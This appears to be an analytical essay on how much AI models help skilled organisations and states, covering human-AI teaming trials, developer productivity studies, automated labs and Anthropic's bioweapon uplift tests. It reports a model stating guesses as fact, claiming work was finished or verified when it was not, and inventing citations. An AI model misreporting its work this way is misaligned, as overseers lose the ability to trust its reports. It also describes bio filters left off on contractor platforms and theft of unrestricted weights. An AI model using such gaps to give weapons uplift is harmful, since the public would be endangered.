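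These participants earned £2.25 each for thinking about an imaginary illness, so they had little reason to persist. The models also date from 2024. Participants could have avoided the omissions by pasting the whole scenario into the chat, which an organisation could teach its staff to do in minutes. But a real patient has no such text to paste, and neither does a scientist whose experiment has just failed. Somebody has to know which facts matter and write them down. Doctors had done this for the trial, so the "model alone" results also depended on expert help.

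Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Evaluators therefore can't assume that tests with simulated users measure what real users get out of a model.

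### When the pair beats both

A user can also add something that the model lacks. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. It measured differences in standard deviations, which makes results from different tasks comparable. People working with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

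That average combines two opposite results. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy and the kind of participants the same across different tasks.

| | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
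| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people had picked at random between their own answer and the AI's, they would have scored the average of the two, which was 77% on birds and 64% on reviews. They beat that average by 13 points on birds but only 5 on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an organisation's experts would gain most from a model in fields where they are still better than it, and might get worse results than the model would alone in fields where they aren't.

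The same pattern appears in research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of the task, although the studies differ in too many other ways to show that this was the reason.

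Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found a more favourable result in data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a model. People scored 55.5% alone and GPT-4o scored 71% alone, but people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. They improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't simply copying its answers. The multiple-choice format probably made it easier for them to benefit from the model than it was for Bean's participants, because each question contained the relevant facts and listed the right answer among the options.

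Riedl and Weidmann also estimated how well each person worked alone and with AI. The two abilities were related, but at least 38% of the variation in skill with AI couldn't be predicted from how well people worked alone. People who were better at inferring what the model knew did better when working with it, but not when working alone. A state that staffs a project with its best scientists therefore won't necessarily get its best users of AI, though it could test for skill with AI when hiring.

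### Can training or a better way of working close the gap?

The best evidence comes from a study of doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

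The researchers had refined the prompt for that last test over several rounds, so the "model alone" result also depended on a skilled operator. Goh and colleagues suggested that training doctors to write better prompts might help. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of the explanations for the doctors' poor results.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) then changed how doctors worked with the model. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 other doctors, and customised GPT-4 using only a long prompt. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis.

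A third trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested 58 doctors in Pakistan, half of them with GPT-4o. According to LUMS, a university whose researchers worked on the trial, all the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of the model's lead captured |
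|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Doctor first, then model (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Model first, then doctor (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | 83% | 71% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because Goh and colleagues report medians and the other trials report means. Still, the doctors in the later trials closed most of the gap with the model, while those with an ordinary chatbot closed almost none of it.

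It's less clear why. Everett's doctors had more experience with generative AI than Goh's, which may explain some of the improvement. In Pakistan, the doctors with and without the model had received the same training, so the trial measures only what the model added for trained doctors. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would also have to give the model to untrained doctors. The Pakistani doctors also scored low without the model, which left much more room to improve.

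Everett's trial also showed that experts can make a model less useful by giving their own view first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's own in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, and in 3% when the model went first. The doctor's view influenced the model even though its instructions were to ignore that view. A senior scientist with a wrong theory could likewise get that theory back from the model and mistake it for independent support.

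### Which of these losses would a state avoid?

Omitted information and poor questions look easy to fix. A specialist operator can supply the whole file, ask open questions and run the same request several times to expose inconsistent answers. A standard prompt can do some of this for people who have never thought to do it. But Everett and colleagues published their prompt, so an amateur could copy the method as easily as a ministry could.

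Recognising a right answer is harder to teach. An AI specialist who knows no biology may get excellent answers from a model and still choose the wrong one, as Zhang's novices did. Choosing well takes subject experts or a reliable way of checking, such as a laboratory, and a state is much more likely than an amateur to have either. Developers therefore have reason to test biologists and AI specialists in teams, as a few have begun to do.

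A trial with unskilled users therefore measures the users' skill as well as the model's ability, so it can understate what skilled users would get. The shortfall was about a factor of two on Zhang's molecular biology questions, and there was almost none on the pathogen questions.

Skilled users may draw out more of a model's ability and still gain less uplift. The doctors in Everett's study closed up to 83% of the gap between their own scores and the model's, but their scores rose only from 75% to 85%, a factor of 1.13. The novices in Zhang's study made poorer use of their models and became 3.4 times as accurate. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the doctors started with much less room to improve.

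Testing a model alone can badly overstate what people achieve with it, as Bean's trial shows. It can also understate what they achieve when they have knowledge the model lacks, as the bird pictures show. An evaluator who wants to know what a state's experts would achieve with a model therefore has to test experts who use it, and compare them with equally good experts who don't have it.

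## What changes when an organisation rebuilds its work around a model?

The doctors in Everett's study got more out of GPT-4 when the researchers changed how each doctor worked with it. An organisation can rearrange a whole project by deciding which jobs people still do, putting its records into a form that a model can read, and feeding each result back to the model so that the model can plan the next step. This reorganisation, known as workflow integration, takes time and money, and trials that give individuals a chatbot don't include it.

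### The slowest part of the work

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a model can do 60 days of the work ten times as fast. Those 60 days shrink to six, but the other 40 don't change, so the project takes 46 days and runs about 2.2 times as fast. If the organisation then rearranges the work so that the model can speed up 90 days of it, the project takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times as fast as it did without the model.

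If a model speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole project runs 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The figures in the table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Share of the work sped up | Speed-up on that share | Length of a 100-day project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 times | 46 days | 2.2 times |
| 60% | 100 times | 40.6 days | 2.5 times |
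| 90% | 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 20% (the rest is laboratory work) | 10 times | 82 days | 1.2 times |

Making the model another ten times faster barely helps the first organisation, whereas reorganising more than doubles its gain. An evaluator who tested the model only on the tasks it does well would see results that suggest a tenfold gain, which is far too high for the project as a whole. Timing the whole project before the organisation had adapted would give a 2.2-fold gain and greatly understate what the organisation could achieve later.

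The formula leaves out time spent checking the model's work. If staff in the first example spent 14 days on this, the project would take 60 days and the overall speed-up would fall to 1.7.

### Software developers who slowed down

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on skilled work is a 2025 trial by METR, which METR (2026) has since followed up. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks in open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

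METR's 2025 paper suggested that unwritten project knowledge was one of the reasons. Someone who has maintained a program for years may know why an odd piece of code is there, or which changes would break something elsewhere, and a model can't learn that from the files. An organisation can write this knowledge down so that the model can use it in every later request, while a novice has none to write down.

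The trial is now out of date, because its data come from February to June 2025 and the tools have changed a great deal since. METR began a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

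METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

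Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back large, open-ended tasks, on which AI might have saved more time. Still, the speed-up may not be enormous even after accounting for selection. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20% even with assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

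Neither trial could measure much of what reorganisation adds. METR chose at random which tasks a developer could use AI for, so nobody could rebuild a whole working week around AI. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but it expects that even more people would refuse, and that design would be less able to detect an effect.

### Faster is not the same as more valuable

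METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged only from 1.4 to 2 times.

People may spend the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one. That would count as a huge gain in speed, but the project would finish no sooner.

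Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

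### Laboratories that feed results back to the model

A laboratory can reorganise its work by letting a model choose the experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, used GPT-5 to improve a routine, harmless procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. In each round, the model proposed eight to ten variations, scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the next prompt. Nobody gave the model scientific advice.

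The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA as the standard one. Most of that gain came from a step that was improved without the feedback loop. For the step that puts the DNA into bacteria, GPT-5 proposed 13 variations in a single batch, with no feedback, and the step improved by a factor of 36. The best variation was a simple change in how to handle the cells. Five rounds of feedback, covering 44 variations, improved the step that joins pieces of DNA by a factor of 2.6.

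The scientists measured each variation only once during the search, so some apparent successes were luck. When they retested the eight best candidates for the joining step, many showed smaller effects. They repeated the experiments on the final procedure three times, so the 79-fold figure is more reliable than the early results. But no team of biologists tried to improve the same procedure without the model, so the figure doesn't measure uplift.

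Robots did most of the handwork in OpenAI's next loop. In February 2026 the company reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals, without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures in six months, or about 160 a day. (OpenAI's web page gives a total of more than 36,000.) The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another research group achieved in 2025. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

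Staff had to change both the laboratory and the model's plans so that they would work together. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. GPT-5's analysis after the first results showed that repeats of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%, so staff reformulated several ingredients to help the robots measure them accurately. The typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 also generated requests for so many new ingredients that staff had it rank them, then bought those they could find.

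These changes make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the model. Before the fourth of the six rounds, staff improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every mixture. For that round they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the $698 method. Performance then jumped, and Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to the combination of changes. They did not run the same robots with human scientists or an ordinary optimisation program choosing the mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people still had to prepare materials and improve procedures.

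The scale of the second loop matters more than the 40% for judging what states could gain. A model alone can't shorten the slow, physical part of a project, but a well-funded laboratory can by buying robots. The robots would speed up its work even without a language model, so only part of that advantage is uplift from AI.

Robots don't always get results as good as people do, either. In the work with Red Queen Bio, one of GPT-5's procedures produced nearly the same relative improvement when a robot carried it out as when human scientists did, but the robot's runs produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies.

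### What AI companies have gained

Among large organisations, AI companies are the easiest to observe using these models. Their staff know the models well and can use them before anyone else, and most of their work is already on computers. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and its August 2026 Risk Report.

| Measure at Anthropic | Reported gain |
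|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, median estimate by 130 research staff, March 2026 | About 4 times |
| Overall pace of AI progress, August 2026 | Less than 2 times |

The gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to what the company is trying to achieve. Anthropic says that the amount of code almost certainly overstates productivity, and that its staff's estimate was probably somewhat high too. But even an accurate fourfold gain could be consistent with the last row. If staff did half of their work four times as fast and the rest at the old speed, they would work only 1.6 times as fast overall. To double their overall pace, they would have to do two-thirds of the work four times as fast.

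Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review that code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up, so it has also given Claude part of the reviewing. It estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its claude.ai service. Handing the next slow step to the model is the same move as going from 60% to 90% in the first example.

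Research is harder to hand over to a model. In its June assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the speed-up was mostly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement. People still mostly decide which problems are worth solving and which results to trust. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and 16 in which it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. Because of such mistakes, people have to keep checking the model's work, which uses up some of the time saved.

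The August Risk Report also covers Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and generating data. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's view that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Anthropic uses "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" as a warning threshold (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

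Anthropic has given several reasons for judging that the pace has not doubled, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes in detail. Scores on the company's combined index of benchmarks have kept rising at about the old rate, apart from a jump with the Mythos models that Anthropic does not attribute to AI doing the research. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems in CoBench, a test built from technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. In June, the company had also cited internal measures of research speed, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons.

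The steady index is weaker evidence than it looks. If each advance in AI is harder to make than the last, progress would have slowed without AI's help, so a steady rate could hide a large speed-up from AI. Mowshowitz raises this possibility, though he doubts that it explains everything. The CoBench score is evidence about whether a model could replace researchers, not about how much faster it makes them. METR (2026) had raised a similar objection to Anthropic's February report, whose argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

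Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has less confidence in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. Even with complete access to its own records, the company can't precisely measure its gain from AI. An outside evaluator estimating a foreign ministry's gain would have much less information.

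### Why most organisations will take longer

Most organisations have not changed nearly as much. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also looked for acceleration in other fields. It found that language models had not yet shortened biotechnology development much, partly because physical work takes time and partly because companies had not rethought how they work. One person it interviewed about robotics estimated a 10% speed-up. A single interview is weak evidence, but both findings fit the last row of the first table, where the model can speed up only a fifth of the work.

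Earlier technologies also took a long time to raise productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories adopted electricity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work.

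Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a more general explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology spends heavily on training and new ways of working, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment. Its measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises. A trial that ends before the rise would understate the eventual gain.

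Reorganising work around AI need not take 40 years. In about 15 months, Anthropic went from writing almost all of its code by hand to having Claude write most of it, and it needed no new buildings to do so. But Anthropic is a young software company that makes the model it adopted. A state weapons laboratory would probably take longer, though how much longer is a guess.

Reorganising is worth the wait only if the project is long enough. Suppose an organisation can start at once and work 2.2 times as fast, or stop for a year to reorganise and then work 5.3 times as fast. A project that would take three years without AI takes about 16 months if the organisation starts at once and 19 months if it reorganises first. A ten-year project takes about 55 months if it starts at once and 35 if it reorganises. The break-even point is a project that would take a little under four years without AI. Long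 projects therefore gain most from reorganising, and states run more of those than criminals or lone attackers do.

Secrecy could take away much of this advantage. A secret programme often divides its work so that each person knows only one part. A model restricted in the same way can't connect a failure in one team with a result in another. Letting the model read everything would give a spy or a careless employee access to all of it in one place. Approvals also slow the feedback that makes a laboratory loop useful. Each experiment in OpenAI's first loop took one or two days. If a security office needed a week to clear the results of every two-day experiment, five rounds would take 45 days instead of ten, and a faster model would hardly shorten the delay.

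A government can avoid some of these delays by giving a small team its own computers, laboratory and authority to act. It can also order people to adopt a new method, whereas a company may have to persuade them. Public evidence doesn't settle whether these advantages outweigh the delays. A state may not get Anthropic's gains as soon as it gets a comparable model, but it could still get them later.

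## What have tests with experts and AI specialists shown?

A state could pair its biologists with AI specialists and give them a model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models included small teams of roughly this kind.

Anthropic's earlier trials mainly tested non-experts. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the plans of people with Claude 4 models much higher and found fewer critical failures in them. RAND had found no benefit in a similar trial with 2023 models. Anthropic attributes the difference to better models, but its participants also had a model that would answer their questions, while one of RAND's models refused many.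 Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people showed no sign of uplift, but the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since even the people without Claude did well.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, one on virology procedures and one on catastrophic scenarios. It then ran these tests on the next two Mythos models.

| Test | People with the model | People without it |
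|---|---|---|
| Crop-disease exercise, Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Six biologists, each with an AI specialist | None |
| Catastrophic biological scenarios, Mythos 5 | Five teams of three: a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models | None reported |
| Chemistry trial, Mythos 5 | Seven chemists working alone | Three chemists working alone |
| Crop-disease exercise, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Five biologists, each with an AI specialist | None |

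Only the chemistry trial and OpenAI's 2024 trial with biologists had comparison groups, and the participants in both worked alone.

### Can a model replace specialist knowledge?

The crop-disease exercise asked for a complete plan to make rice resistant to a hypothetical engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. Six biologists with doctorates took part in June. Three were plant disease specialists, including two of the world's leading experts on rice blast, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans for scientific quality and feasibility, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had removed the specialists' knowledge advantage.

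With six teams, chance could easily have produced this ranking. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but would also be unsurprising if specialists had a modest advantage that six teams were too few to reveal.

It is also unclear how big an advantage the specialists would have had without the model. Suppose both groups scored 80 out of 100 with it. If specialists would have scored 70 without the model and generalists 40, the model erased a 30-point gap. If both would have scored 60, there was no gap to erase, and the task did not depend much on knowing about rice blast. Anthropic would have needed to test teams without the model to tell which was the case.

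The comparison is also harder to interpret because each biologist worked with a different AI specialist. Riedl and Weidmann found that people vary a great deal in how well they use a model, so a generalist biologist could have beaten a specialist biologist by having a more skilled partner.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the order changed. Two specialist teams slightly outscored three generalist teams, though the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest mark for innovation. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise but that specialists kept a small advantage. Specialists could spot subtle technical problems, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes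 that the model had not mentioned.

The two exercises together make it fairly plausible that a good biologist with a good AI partner can do planning work close to a specialist's standard. Most large states already have specialists, so they may gain little. A country with many competent biologists that lacks one rare kind of expert could gain much more.

### Two days instead of three months?

The graders in June also estimated how long each team's work would have taken without AI tools. Their estimates averaged 72.5 working days and ranged from 40 to 95. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, which would make them about 36 times as fast. However, Anthropic doesn't state whether the estimates were for one person or a pair. If they were for one person, they should be compared with each pair's combined four working days, which gives a gain of about 18 times.

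Experts can badly misjudge how much time AI saves. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they were judging their own work. The graders had to imagine people doing something that nobody had done. Models also produce long, detailed documents quickly, so a grader estimating how long one would take to write by hand may include time for detail that a human team would sensibly have left out.

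Still, the finding that the model saved time is more believable than the estimate of how much it saved. The graders would have had to be wrong by a very large factor for it to have saved none. Even if their average was three times too high, the work would have taken 24 days without AI.

Participants in the September exercise were even more positive. According to Anthropic, seven of the nine who gave a view said the task would have been impossible without the model. They presumably meant impossible in 16 hours, because the earlier graders thought people could do such work in a few months.

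None of the teams had to carry out its plan. If laboratory and field work took another 750 working days, cutting the planning from 72.5 days to two would shorten the project from about 822 days to 752, a gain of less than 10%. A plan could save more time than that if it prevented failed experiments, or waste more if it was bad. Nobody can tell whether these plans were good without testing them in a laboratory.

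### What happened when teams planned for harm

The five-team trial comes closest to the make-up of a small state programme, because each team had someone who understood biology, someone who understood operations and someone who knew how to use a model. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of the work. But all five chose the same general class of agent, and reviewers who tested the plans for weaknesses found critical gaps in every one.

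Anthropic describes the members of these teams as experts when it explains the test's design, but refers to "non-expert teams" when it gives the results. It may mean that they had doctorates but no background in weapons. A state programme might have people with that background, so the result may not apply to it. The teams also reported their own uplift, and there was no comparison team working without the model.

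The chemistry trial did have a comparison group, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift over the internet alone, with most ratings around moderate, but it doesn't publish the individual scores. With groups this small, the difference would be statistically significant under a standard rank test only if the chemist with the model scored higher in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairs of one chemist from each group.

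Specialists in chemical weapons defence and related fields also questioned Mythos 5 freely. They rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. The biology panel's typical rating was lower, though two of its members thought the model equalled or exceeded a knowledgeable specialist. An outside panel run by the consultancy Deloitte found Mythos 5 more capable than Mythos Preview.

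The experts found that the model performed scientific tasks better when the user had more expertise and more skill in using it. This supports the argument that trials with novices miss part of what an expert could get from a model. However, the same tests also showed a benefit for people without specialist expertise, and Anthropic did not measure whether the experts' results improved more than those of non-specialists.

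### Which mistakes could an organisation fix?

Many of the same faults appeared in both rounds of testing. Some look much less serious for an organisation than for a lone user. The right-hand column of the table combines the findings in Anthropic's two system cards with what an organisation could reasonably be expected to do.

| Fault | What an organisation could do about it |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 invented citations and data | Use software that checks sources |
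| It lost track of requirements in long sessions | Use a scaffold that keeps notes |
| It made arithmetic errors | Have a program or a chemist redo the calculation |
| It presented guesses as confidently as established figures | Have experts derive the important figures independently |
| It proposed over-optimistic plans and needlessly complicated designs | Have experienced scientists challenge them |
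| It seldom had new ideas | Rely on its own scientists |
| Nobody tested its designs | Test them in a laboratory |

Anthropic expected better software and prompts to reduce the first two faults. By September this had apparently begun to happen with invented citations, which Mythos 5.1 almost never produced. Instead, it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, which is harder to catch without knowing the field.

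Several of the other faults mainly affect people who can't recognise them. Reviewers noticed that Mythos 5 sometimes detected a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. Mythos 5.1 told users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, but readily revised its plan when somebody objected. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A large organisation can assign people solely to look for such errors, but this takes time, which reduces the gain from using the model.

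Prompting and software helped somewhat with the faults of Mythos 5.1, but the gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort. Neither the specialists nor the generalists got new ideas from the model, and when they reworded a request, it came back to the same design. If a programme is stuck because nobody knows how to solve one very hard problem, as Montague expects for truly new biological agents, a model that combines published ideas quickly may not get it past that problem.

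Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try to design a new or enhanced agent. The model did a substantial share of the design work and, unusually given the other findings, challenged weak ideas. But reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, mainly because of gaps in the procedures and practical details. The fellows also needed their own scientific training to ask useful questions. This is evidence against the simplest version of the concern, that anyone with a strong model can get an expert's results.

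### Large uplift, but below the threshold

After the June tests, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 "can likely accelerate well-resourced expert teams at novel bioweapon development" and would materially raise their chances of success. It still decided that the model fell below its threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace the scarce specialists such work now requires, rather than on how much it helps them.

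The strongest evidence for placing the model above the threshold was the success of the generalist teams. Anthropic also pointed to the capsid-prediction test and to several reviewers who said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. Its main evidence against was the model's lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, including its failure to see how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic called the decision much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

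Two more general considerations also counted against the model. First, in Anthropic's experience, AI does worse in real work than in neatly specified tests. The company has seen this most clearly in software but believes it is true in biology too. Second, getting the best scientific results took substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often several rounds of work. The model's performance fell quickly when the user steered it badly.

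Both considerations are reassuring about novices, but the second is much less reassuring about states, which can hire scientists and AI specialists and give them time for as many rounds as they need. If results depend heavily on the user, a discount that is right for the average user will be too large for the best users. Anthropic partly answered this point in September, when it said that getting the most out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for expert researchers with long experience of language models.

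The gap between tests and real work is a better reason for caution about states. The teams in the crop-disease exercise had a clear question, two uninterrupted days and no need to make anything work. A real programme would have to coordinate many people over years, deal with failed experiments and keep its work secret. That gap may narrow as the programme reorganises around the model, but a two-day exercise can't show by how much.

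Anthropic put extra biological safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, even though the model was below the threshold. It offered the unrestricted biological abilities only to users it had vetted. Its response therefore depended less on the threshold decision than one might expect. It kept the same approach for Mythos 5.1.

### A more capable model with similar ratings

In the September tests of Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, 3 meant it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant it provided insights that few experts could offer. The biology experts' median score was 2. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower, even though it did modestly better overall on the chemical and biological tests. No expert gave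 either model a 4.

Anthropic tested the same model on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory questions with images. It scored 58%, against an expert average of 22%. Biologists' median rating put the model a step below another specialist in usefulness, though the benchmark alone might suggest it would be far more useful than one. The difference arises partly because a specialist has to judge a whole plan, in which one serious mistake can outweigh many correct answers.

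The ratings may still be too low, because the reviewers used an early helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that some of its weaknesses were worse than in the finished model. The finished model had similar weaknesses, though, so this probably doesn't change the overall conclusion.

A score of 2 would also mean different things to different users. It represents faster work and help with neighbouring fields, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues expected specialists to gain. A programme with 100 scientists could benefit a great deal from saving each of them a few hours a week, but the saved hours might make little difference if one missing insight was holding the programme back.

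### How likely did Anthropic think a catastrophe was?

As well as assessing what a model can do, the company's August 2026 Risk Report estimated the chance that somebody would develop and use a new biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. The figures multiplied together in the table come from Mowshowitz, who quotes and summarises the report.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
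| A capable actor tries | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Somebody then uses the weapon, or it escapes, within ten years | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

Mowshowitz reports overall estimates ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends of that range are ten times the figures for one actor, which would be consistent with about ten actors being capable of trying.

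A model mostly affects the second step. If it doubled the chance of success, it would double the total risk. At the high end of the range, the risk would rise by two percentage points, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25 per decade. At the low end, it would rise by only 0.005 points. So even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave the size of the danger very uncertain, because most of the uncertainty is about what governments and armed groups intend to do.

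Mowshowitz thinks the high estimates are too low. He says that, according to the report itself, the first step is probably under way, and he points to past accidents as a reason to expect more escapes. If he is right about the report, the first objection matters a lot, because a single state that was certainly trying, with a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of use or escape, would account for the whole 1-in-50 estimate.

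Anthropic expects AI to give well-resourced actors little help with known weapons, since they could already make them. It is more concerned about help with new ones. Mowshowitz objects that it still matters if AI makes a known weapon much easier to produce. He is right that cost and speed matter, but an organisation that could already make a weapon and has chosen not to may have reasons that a faster method would not change.

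The Risk Report rated the danger from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to a news report carried by Webull. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers, although none met the threshold for replacing experts. The low rating therefore describes how likely a catastrophe is and doesn't mean that a state would get little help.

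### Could a state get the unrestricted model?

The expert tests mostly used versions of the model that did not refuse, so their results apply to a hostile state only if it can get a similar model. In June, Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting one if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model's weights. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

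The August Risk Report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that was easier to exploit, and which the company has since closed. For 11 months, until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors evaluate its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but often not strictly enough to stop even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

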